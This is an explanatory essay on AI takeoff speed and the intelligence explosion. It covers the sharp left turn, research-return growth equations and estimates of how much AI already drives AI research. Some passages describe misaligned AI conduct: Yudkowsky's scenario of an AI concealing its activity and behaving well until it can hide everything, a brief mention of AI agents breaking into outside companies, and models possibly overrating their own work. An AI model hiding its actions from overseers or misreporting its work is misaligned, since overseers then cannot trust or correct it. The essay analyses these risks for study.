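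A knowledge overhang is harder to estimate. An AI system that learned to reason well would not have to rediscover what people have already written down, and it could process far more of that material than any person could read. Current models have already been trained on much of it, so some of the overhang is gone, but a model can be trained on two papers and still fail to use one to solve a problem in the other.

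### Thresholds in what AI is worth

AI ability might rise smoothly while its effects jump, just as a slightly better boat may be the first one that can reach the next island. AI Impacts gives an economic reason why such thresholds should matter less than they seem to. If a gun firing at 500 metres a second is worth 100 times as much as a slower one, gunmakers will spend up to nearly 100 times as much to build it, well before it becomes cheap. The first such gun is much better but also much more expensive, so the buyer sees no great leap in value for money.

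This works best when people can see the reward in advance and pay for partial progress. They couldn't do so with nuclear weapons. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* recounts that even most physicists didn't think such weapons were possible until a few years before their use. AI Impacts' *What’s up with nuclear weapons?* concludes that people apparently discovered them after they were already worth building. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that the technical progress included producing enough uranium and plutonium as well as working out the physics, although a commenter there objects that this explains away a real discontinuity.

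The economic argument is also of little use for predicting harms that no customer is paying for. An attack that stops halfway may be worth almost nothing to a criminal, so a modest gain in capability can make a model much more dangerous if the model goes from stalling midway to finishing, as happened on AISI's simulated network.

Yudkowsky expects an especially sharp threshold because laws and institutions hold back weaker systems. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference when trials and approval take months. AI could therefore improve for years with modest effects on the economy, until a system was capable enough to get around the people and rules in its way. The claim about delay is convincing, but the claim that a system could get around institutions is much more speculative, because it assumes the abilities that the argument is meant to make us worry about.

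### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague and co-author, predicts in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that AI systems will at some point start to work very well in areas far from their training, including areas that let them reshape the world. He calls this abrupt gain in ability the *sharp left turn*, and he expects the systems' alignment not to carry over with their abilities. In a follow-up, he says the turn is likely to break many of the alignment properties that a system had before.

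The usual reason for expecting this difference is that experience corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. An engineer who misunderstands gravity will build bridges that fall down, whatever the bridges are for. There is therefore some reason to expect a system that reasons well in one field to reason well in others, but no comparable pressure makes it want what people want. Supporters again point to evolution, which shaped people to have children, yet people became clever enough to invent contraception and use it to avoid having them.

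*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also presents the opposite view, that alignment generalises farther than ability. Judging a result is often easier than producing it. Most of us can tell a good meal from a bad one without being able to cook, and an AI system might know what people would want in situations that it can't yet handle. The review partly reconciles the two views by considering how much autonomy the system has. People can correct a closely supervised system as it enters a new field, but one that learns and acts by itself may drift far before anyone intervenes. Its author ends up mostly pessimistic.

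Christiano's broader case for gradual progress suggests another answer. AI will be very powerful before it is incredibly powerful, so alignment failures should show up first in systems that people can still stop. Yudkowsky objects that the weaker systems may behave well for the wrong reason. An AI that could hide only 95% of what it was doing would expect to get caught, so it would do nothing suspicious, and its operators would be pleased. A slightly better system that could hide everything would act, so a small gain in ability would completely change how the AI behaves.

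This is a serious objection to relying on good behaviour as evidence, and it applies even if every measure of capability rises smoothly. But it depends on the system knowing quite accurately how well it can hide. A system that overestimated this ability, or didn't plan that far ahead, would give people a warning. The AI agents that broke into outside companies in 2026 were not biding their time, though we can't infer from them what a more capable system would do.

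### How fast a "slow" takeoff is

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. AI Impacts quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's durations from *Superintelligence*: decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. Christiano instead proposed a test based on world output, the total value of the goods and services the world produces. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. If the periods overlapped, the fast year could account for both doublings.

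An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. At 3% a year, roughly the normal rate, doubling takes about 23 years. So even the early part of Christiano's "slow" takeoff is roughly six times as fast as normal. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. If doublings of eight, four, two and one years followed each other directly, the economy would grow sixteenfold in 15 years, with growth below 10% a year for the first eight. By Bostrom's definitions, the last stages would count as moderate.

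Christiano argues that a slower takeoff means AI changes the world sooner, because weaker systems would already be transforming the economy before the most powerful ones arrived. Yudkowsky rejects this description. He mainly expects economic growth to stay at about 5% a year until AI kills everyone, with no period of extraordinary prosperity to serve as a warning.

The test measures the economy, not AI itself. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that AI could develop gradually and still have little effect on total output until very late. Suppose AI accounts for 0.01 units of an economy of 100, and its part grows tenfold every year while the rest grows by 3%.

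| Year | AI's part | The rest | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 103 | 103 |
| 2 | 1 | 106 | 107 |
| 3 | 10 | 109 | 119 |
| 4 | 100 | 113 | 213 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 116 | 1,116 |

Output grows by only 19% in the first three years. The first one-year doubling begins shortly after year 3, with no four-year doubling before it, so this takeoff is fast by Christiano's test. Yet AI's part of output grows at a constant rate throughout, so someone tracking that part would have seen the apparent jump in total output coming for years.

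The opposite error is also possible. Slow adoption or strict regulation could keep output growing normally while AI became very dangerous, since a system doesn't need to raise world output to help someone attack a power grid. Christiano's test helps assess whether society would feel the effects of AI before the most powerful systems arrived, but it is a poor guide to how soon a particular threat will become realistic.

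*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* concludes from the debate that the slower the takeoff people expect, the more they should invest in the ability to steer governments and companies, and the less in solving every technical detail beforehand. But Christiano's slow takeoff would still strain governments badly. If work on a law began at the start of the four-year doubling and the law took three years to pass and put into effect, the world economy would be 68% larger by the time the law applied, compared with 9% at the normal growth rate.

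## The feedback-loop argument for an intelligence explosion

AI progress could also accelerate if AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Each system only has to help build a better one a little sooner than people would have alone, so the argument doesn't depend on a missing insight or a leap between one system and the next. If that went on long enough, years of progress could fit into months, which is roughly what researchers now mean by an *intelligence explosion*.

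### Good's argument and its modern form

The British statistician I. J. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better machine. He thought the explosion might end in utopia or in human extermination, and that it was therefore important to give the machines the aim of serving people.

Good's better-known version of the argument is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and people would never need to invent anything again.

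This shows that improvement could continue without people, but not that it would speed up. If one machine improves on the last by 10 points, the next by 5, the next by 2.5 and so on, the total gain never exceeds 20 points. The gains could also stay the same size while each redesign took twice as long as the one before.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes a more careful argument, which compares the gains from AI research with its growing difficulty. Its modern form has five premises:

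1. AI systems take over the work of AI research.
2. Better AI gives a developer more and better AI researchers, and they produce better AI.
3. These gains outrun the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.
4. Nothing else, such as a shortage of computing power, holds progress back.
5. The speed-up lasts long enough to matter.

The modern argument usually concerns software, because a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

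Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computing power could run the equivalent of 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten. Leading companies now employ thousands. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, per day. Chan and colleagues divide this by the roughly 500,000 tokens that models produced on a set of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, which they treat as a researcher's working day. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power to run than current systems, and that OpenAI would use none of its computing power to serve customers.

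Adding more AI researchers may not be enough to cause an intelligence explosion. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) points out that the usual models let enough weak researchers replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, which Tadepalli finds implausible. He separates efficiency, meaning how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI has mastered, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion in his model requires both to improve fast enough, because the tasks that still need people limit progress if only efficiency improves, and the same chips have to cover more tasks if only capability improves.

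### The growth equation

Economists use a standard equation for the growth of ideas, and Chan and colleagues apply it to AI. Let A be the quality of AI software. It doubles, for example, when a developer can get the same performance from half the computing power. Let E be the amount of research labour. Then

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where dA/dt is the speed at which software improves.

The exponent λ describes how much extra researchers help. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the speed of progress. If it is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work, doubling the workforce raises the speed by only 41%. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same, software improves by the same absolute amount each year, so its percentage growth rate halves each time its quality doubles.

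While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. If a new system needs half as much computing power to run, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Research labour is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA for some constant k, and

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × (kA)^λ = cA^(1+λ−β), with c = k^λ

Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate, cA^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, growth speeds up as software improves. If λ is smaller, software keeps improving but at a falling rate. Researchers therefore define the *returns to research effort* as

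r = λ/β

If r is 2, each doubling of research effort doubles software quality twice in the long run. When r is above 1, the improved software adds more than enough labour to offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

The step from A to E is easiest to defend when progress makes systems cheaper to run. If progress makes them smarter instead, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the systems' value as researchers rises in proportion to A, an assumption they admit is potentially questionable.

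It is also unclear how much each extra copy would add. In the discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, one participant imagines copying an excellent engineer. He expects the copies to add output almost in proportion to their number, because every copy is as good as the original, whereas a company that hires more people has to settle for weaker ones. A critic agrees about the first few copies but expects diminishing returns after that. The critic is probably right about very large numbers, since a million copies of one researcher would tend to have the same ideas and blind spots.

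### Tenfold faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, the averages of central estimates for three fields of AI research. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. Each doubling then takes about 76% as long as the one before.

For progress to become ten times faster, software quality has to double log₂(10) ÷ 0.39 ≈ 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine. They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double the efficiency of training. The total is

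4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The result is very different if extra researchers help less. The table keeps β at 1.01 and changes only λ.

| | λ = 1.40, r ≈ 1.39 | λ = 1.01, r = 1 | λ = 0.71, r ≈ 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 10 months |
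| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 24 months |
| All nine doublings | 17 months | 40.5 months | 107 months |
| Growth rate afterwards | 11 times the original | Unchanged | 15% of the original |

With r at 0.70, AI still does all the research, but the same progress takes almost nine years, and each further doubling takes longer than the last. Fully automating AI research is therefore not enough to cause an intelligence explosion.

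The 17 months may be too long, because the calculation starts at today's pace and leaves out any immediate gain from replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones. But the value of λ looks too high. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would multiply the speed of progress by 2.6, although duplicated work should make the factor less than 2. Tadepalli doesn't allow λ to exceed 1. If we reduce λ to 1 and keep r the same, β becomes 0.72, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. That is still very fast, but the timetable depends on λ as well as r.

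### How uncertain r is

Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI. The central estimates ranged from about 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% credible interval is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values below 1, at which progress fades. With β at 1.01, an r of 0.38 would make each doubling take about one and a half times as long as the last, while an r of 3.21 would make it take about a fifth as long.

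These intervals probably understate the uncertainty, because the data are weak. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by the number of published papers. This misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in language models, which owe much to computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume that the rate was constant. They acknowledge that earlier estimates of λ were unrealistically high, but hope that the ratio of λ to β is more reliable than either number alone.

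The growth of computing power may have pushed the estimates of r upward. Suppose that over some period research effort doubles and software quality quadruples. Output has then doubled twice for one doubling of input, so r appears to be 2. But some improvements work well only on large computers. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training uses a lot of computing power but fairly small ones otherwise. If one of the two doublings depended on bigger computers, the true r is only 1. The lower figure is the relevant one because an explosion driven by software alone would have to continue with roughly fixed hardware.

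Researchers also need computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill show that one simple adjustment for this would put all their estimates below 1. But Whitfill and Wu (2025) found in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that how much limited compute matters depends heavily on the model they use.

Other errors may make r look too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run and better tools for AI agents. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research inside AI companies, so including it would show a smaller increase in effort for the same progress. Nobody knows how these errors balance out. The central estimates justify taking an explosion seriously, but not expecting one on a particular timetable.

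### Why faster growth need not reach infinity

In Chan and colleagues' equation, software quality eventually reaches infinity if r is above 1. With their numbers, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them would finish in about 19 months, two months after the tenfold speed-up. They don't believe this would happen, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

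Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the infinity comes partly from the choice of equation. He also uses r, but for the exponent 1+λ−β instead of the ratio λ/β. With Chan and colleagues' numbers, both quantities are about 1.39 because β is close to 1. If λ were 0.7 and β 0.5, the ratio would be 1.4 and the exponent 1.2. Under both definitions, growth accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when it is below 1.

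Ord's counterexample is

dA/dt = A log A

The equation dA/dt = A ln A could describe a workforce of A researchers who each become slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn from one another. The growth rate keeps rising, so A grows faster than any exponential. If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is always finite. If dA/dt = A² instead, A becomes infinite after half a unit of time from the same start.

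Ord's more important point is that improvement happens in rounds. A developer has to design a system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If it never falls below some minimum, even a second, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so A can't become infinite by then, however large the gains are.

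Suppose the first round takes 12 months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The rounds then take 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on. Infinitely many rounds would fit into two years, and A would become infinite even if each round added only one point. But if round n takes 12/n months, the rounds take 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, and their total has no limit. The time per round still shrinks towards zero, but too slowly for A to become infinite by any date.

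Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could shorten every round without limit. Some feedback loops take decades, such as inventing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology. Others take seconds, such as having an AI agent rewrite the software tools around it, but those would probably run out of improvements unless the underlying model changed too. He thinks growth could plausibly accelerate as AI removed human delays, settle at a very fast but constant rate, and then level off.

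The last few months of the 17-month calculation are much less reliable than the first few. By the ninth doubling, the calculation has software quality doubling in about two weeks, while a large training run can now take three months or more. The calculation could still be right if developers keep improving the same model after training, or if each new model brings several doublings at once.

Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also finds that the length of the cycle limits the speed of self-improvement. He defines a reproduction number, similar to the multiplication factor in a nuclear chain reaction, that compares the help AI gives to later research with the growing difficulty of that research. When the number is above 1, the effect of a small improvement grows from one cycle to the next. If the number is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, that effect needs at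 least 23 months to double, no matter how many researchers or chips the developer adds.

In Burtsev's model, fast progress doesn't prove that AI is driving it, because a developer can move quickly by spending more. Progress can be slow at first even when the reproduction number is above 1. Several companies can also have a self-amplifying loop together when none has one alone. Suppose that each of two companies keeps 0.7 of a gain in its own next cycle and picks up 0.4 of the other's. Neither could sustain the process alone, but together they turn each point of progress into 1.1 points in the next cycle. Limits on one company's use of AI in research might therefore do little if others kept learning from each other.

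### Different claims with the same name

People may mean different things by an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues mean that AI compresses years of advances into months or less. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power. A mathematical *singularity*, in which some quantity becomes infinite at a finite date, is a much stronger claim. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the usual route to a singularity as hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity itself, and calls sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption.

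Self-sustaining acceleration can be too slow to compress years of progress into months. If β is 1 and r is 1.05, each doubling of software quality takes 97% as long as the last. Progress would become ten times faster only after about ten years and 66 doublings. Software quality would almost certainly reach some physical limit first.

Years of progress could also happen in months without self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose r is only 0.70, but replacing human researchers with AI makes progress ten times faster on the first day. The nine doublings in the right-hand column of the table would then take less than 11 months instead of 107. At today's pace, they would take more than three years. Chan and colleagues say that an explosion in their sense requires self-sustaining acceleration, but a large enough one-off gain would pose much the same problem for society.

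The "years into months" claim is the one that matters for the threat models, because a bank that has to replace a security check, or a government that has to stockpile vaccines, needs time to do it even if software quality stays finite. Ord himself warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers.

How explosive growth looks also depends on the measure. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate in Elo points, the standard rating for players, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. METR's time horizon could become infinite even if a system's intelligence were limited. Ord explains that this would mean only that the system could do the kinds of task in the test perfectly at any length. It might still be poor at learning from experience or at creative work.

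### Thorstad on growth that has to last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) is willing to grant that general intelligence is a sensible idea and that AI might approach the human level. But he doubts that self-improving AI would then quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, as an intelligence explosion requires. He argues that the claim of such rapid growth is extraordinary and that its supporters need correspondingly strong evidence. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double, is a thousand times greater before 18 months have passed, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

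Thorstad warns against extrapolating a curve just because it has been rising quickly. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbolic curve to world population and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. Instead, growth slowed, and the world now has a little over eight billion people.

He also argues that good ideas get harder to find because the easy ones are found first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18. The industry kept doubling its hardware's capacity about every two years only by hugely increasing the people and money it put into research.

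The modern argument already accounts for the growing difficulty of ideas through β, so that difficulty doesn't refute it. The argument depends on whether the AI workforce would grow faster than the difficulty, and computer chips are a surprisingly favourable example. At a doubling every two years, hardware became about three million times as powerful from 1971 to 2014, while research became only 18 times as hard. If programs running on those chips had done the research, their number could have grown far more than was needed to offset the added difficulty. However, chip research also needs laboratories and factories, and AI software may have a much lower r.

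The population forecast is a better warning. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer that found the population growth rate rising roughly in proportion to population over the last million years, so growth did accelerate for a long time. The acceleration ended when richer people began to have fewer children, and a larger economy no longer led to a larger population. AI developers have a strong incentive to turn better software into more AI researchers, but that process could also stop, for example if paying customers outbid the research department for computing power or a government limited its use.

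Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is most convincing against Bostrom's model or the claim that a machine could surpass people as far as people surpass mice. It is less convincing against the claim that years of progress could fit into months. Chan and colleagues' calculation requires software to become about 500 times better on fixed hardware, which is a little over three years of progress at today's rate. They concede that r must eventually fall below 1 and that nobody knows how much room for improvement remains. Still, assuming that three more years of gains are possible is much more modest than assuming growth through many orders of magnitude of intelligence.

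### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC benchmark of abstract puzzles, objected to Good's argument in his essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence develops in a particular body, environment and culture, and is specialised for the problems found there, rather than being a property of a brain that can simply be increased. Most of what people can do depends on books, tools and other people, and many people with extraordinarily high IQs achieve nothing extraordinary. No individual has ever designed a mind greater than their own, so Chollet saw no reason to expect a single machine to do it.

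This is a strong objection to a lone machine that thinks its way to superintelligence, but the modern argument involves many AI systems doing research inside a company, with its code, its computers and everything people have published. There might be millions of them, and they could build on each other's results much as human scientists do. They wouldn't have to be good at everything. AI research suits AI better than most human work does, because it is mostly digital and often gives quick, clear measures of success.

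Chollet also pointed out that science already improves itself, because scientists build better instruments and computers that help them do more science. Yet in his view scientific progress has been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists and their funding have grown exponentially, because each field gets harder and larger groups are more difficult to coordinate.

Whether progress looks linear depends on the scale, as the chess ratings show. The more direct reply is that scientific advances have never produced new scientists. A better microscope helps a biologist, but a new biologist still takes more than twenty years to raise and train. When an AI system becomes cheaper to run, its developer can run more copies as researchers the same day. This is the main reason to think AI research could progress differently from earlier science, although having more researchers does not speed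 up the parts of research that depend on slow experiments.

Chollet's emphasis on surroundings still matters for what an explosion would produce. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would make current methods work in fields with no clear way to score the results. AI systems might therefore improve enormously at writing software but much more slowly at tasks that require feedback from the physical world. That kind of explosion would help someone attack a computer network more than it would help someone grow a virus.

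## Whether the feedback loop is strong enough today

The returns to research effort, r, describe what would happen once AI does all the research, but people still do much of it. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively conclude that the help today's models give isn't enough to keep progress speeding up by itself, though they think the feedback loop is getting stronger.

### Three responses multiplied together

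Cunningham and colleagues follow a gain once around the loop. Better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model adds to the company's research effort, and the extra effort finds better algorithms. Progress keeps accelerating without outside help if

(response of algorithmic progress to research effort) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to algorithmic progress) > 1

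Each response is an *elasticity*, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If the product of the elasticities is 1, a 10% gain in algorithms leads to another 10% gain. If the product is 0.5, the same gain leads to a further gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on toward zero.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how algorithms respond to effort by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both triple each year, so this response is 1. They estimate how capability responds to algorithms from how ECI scores rise with training compute, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more compute does. On their figures, tripling either training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds about 7 points. They define capability so that each ECI point multiplies it by the same factor, which makes this second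 response about 6.5.

For the loop to sustain itself, the remaining response, of research effort to AI capability, therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means one more ECI point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

Nobody has measured this last response directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate from the recent past. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

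4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% per point. The product of the three responses is then about 0.56, well short of 1. To reach the threshold, staff would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points.

A loop below the threshold can still add substantially to progress. At 0.56, a 10% gain from human work brings a further 5.6%, then 3.1%, and so on, for a total of about 23%. If the figures stayed the same, AI would eventually more than double the effect of contributions from people and new chips, but progress would slow if those contributions stopped growing.

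### How much the 9% can bear

The fourfold figure is probably too high. It comes from staff estimating their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues say it is very likely an overestimate. METR (2026) criticized a staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and cited its own research showing that people judge such gains poorly. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points is only about 4% per point.

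People's work is also only part of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing frontier models. If we weight the fourfold gain by that share, total research effort grows by a factor of about 1.6, or 3% per point.

Other weaknesses in the estimate could make the loop look weaker than it is. The fourfold gain comes from users of Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between Sonnet and Opus 4.8. If the right gap were ten points, the same gain would be about 15% per point, close to the threshold. The 9% is also an average. If the benefit of each new point had risen linearly from zero, the latest point would be worth about 19%, enough for the loop to sustain itself already.

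The speed of algorithmic progress matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but a 2026 estimate that covers more of the development process is ten times. With research effort still tripling, that would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. However, effort has probably grown faster too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If companies are putting in much more effort for the same progress, the threshold goes back up.

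A reasonable best guess is that the feedback loop is not yet strong enough, but changing one uncertain input can reverse that conclusion. The guess is more likely to be right if the true productivity gain is twofold than if it is fourfold.

There is better evidence that the loop is strengthening. Going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did almost nothing for AI researchers, because neither model could do their work, whereas going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped them considerably. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an Anthropic test that compared Claude's research decisions with those of the company's human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably approaching it.

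### What the companies measure

Anthropic tries to track how much of its research Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, which divided AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far AI automates it. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 no person is involved.

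Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. Anthropic's own models produced these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records, and may have rated their own work too generously. Outsiders may soon be able to check the ratings. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organisations access comparable to its employees'.

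The 26% is also a share of the work, not a speedup. Suppose it corresponded to 26% of researchers' time, and Claude reduced that time to zero. The other 74% would still take as long, so the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. Claude helps with much of the rest, so the actual gain could be larger, but the index can't show how much larger.

OpenAI claims to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work. Before June, total agent time was less than total human working time. But an agent doesn't necessarily accomplish in eight hours what a person does in a day.

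OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, excluding uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, somebody had to intervene at least once. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. The "intern" label therefore seems fair, because an intern also does useful work on problems somebody else has chosen and needs help along the way.

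None of this directly measures how much faster AI is improving. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic judged in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

That judgement is compatible with a fourfold gain in productivity, because researchers who work faster still have to wait for experiments. The dispute is over how much the waiting matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes Anthropic's estimate that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain the company observes, which would be about fortyfold. The post's own guess is that making researchers work five times as fast would be enough, and it reads a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project as implying about eight times.

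If progress rises as a fixed power of researchers' speed, a true fourfold gain in speed would make progress about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate, 1.6 times on the AI Futures figure and 1.8 times on Redwood Research's. All three are below 2, so Anthropic's finding doesn't settle which estimate is right. But the estimates differ greatly on how close the company is to doubling its pace. On Redwood's figure, progress would double if researchers went from four times as fast to five.

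METR objected that another part of Anthropic's earlier argument missed the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI could do all the research. This gap is important because a company can pass the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration while people still do some of the work.

### Outside tests, and the difference between level and rate

AI systems still have trouble doing research on their own. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), which draws lessons from four autonomous attempts and finds weaknesses in both taste (the choice of ideas) and execution. Four attempts are too few to show how often such systems fail, but the problems with execution count against the view that people are now needed only to choose the ideas.

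Chan and colleagues give examples on the other side. AI systems have found better solutions than human experts to one problem in AI safety research, and in some settings they predict more accurately which research ideas will work. An automated system also wrote a paper that passed peer review, although for a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than for the main conference. Meanwhile, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

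Another reason for doubt is that AI can become much more capable without improving any faster. Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but largely steady, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration would eventually make progress faster. A model that gains ten points every year gets steadily better at research, but if its growing contribution to research were enough to speed up progress, it should gain more than ten points a year in later years.

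A steady rate is therefore evidence against a strong feedback loop so far, particularly since companies have also been adding staff and chips. It is weaker evidence about the next year or two. AI led almost none of Anthropic's research in February, so models released by September could have benefited only a little from the later increase in AI-led research. AI might also be offsetting a slowdown that would have happened without it.

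### Compute for experiments

An AI company can run more copies of its model as researchers, but they all need chips to test their ideas. Most research compute already goes to testing ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate from companies' past spending whether labour can replace this compute. If it can, a million AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing experiments better. If it can't, most of them would be waiting for compute. The two ways they model compute give opposite answers. Labour seems to replace compute fairly well when compute is simply counted, but if experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, progress requires both and is limited by compute.

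The size of experiments matters so much because it limits how many a company can run. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1% as much compute as the largest training run, and a company has ten times as much compute for experiments as for that run. It can do 1,000 experiments. If better algorithms then make all training twice as efficient, the company can train a model that is effectively twice as large, but useful experiments have to be twice as large too, so it can still do only 1,000, however many AI researchers it has.

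Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that a software-driven explosion would not be possible if experiments need to grow in proportion, but they say nobody knows whether experiments do need to. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and AI might improve those predictions. Some improvements don't need experiments. But small tests could miss ideas that, like the transformer, work much better at large scale.

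Cunningham and colleagues suggest that this pattern might change, because companies expected to have ever more compute and so had little incentive to look for algorithms that work well with less. If chips became the main constraint, AI researchers might look for such algorithms and find them. That is plausible, but there is no track record to show how much progress this search would bring.

Companies can also use the revenue from better models to buy more chips. This adds an economic loop to the research loop, and the two together could sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. The economic loop is slower, though, because it requires building data centres. In the United States, local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

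OpenAI's experience in August suggests that compute is so scarce that researchers use whatever they can get. After the company restricted work on Astra, the compute going to one kind of training for models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Researchers working on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute.

### Data

Models have learned mainly from internet text and human demonstrations. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also be unable to demonstrate tasks that AI already does better than they do.

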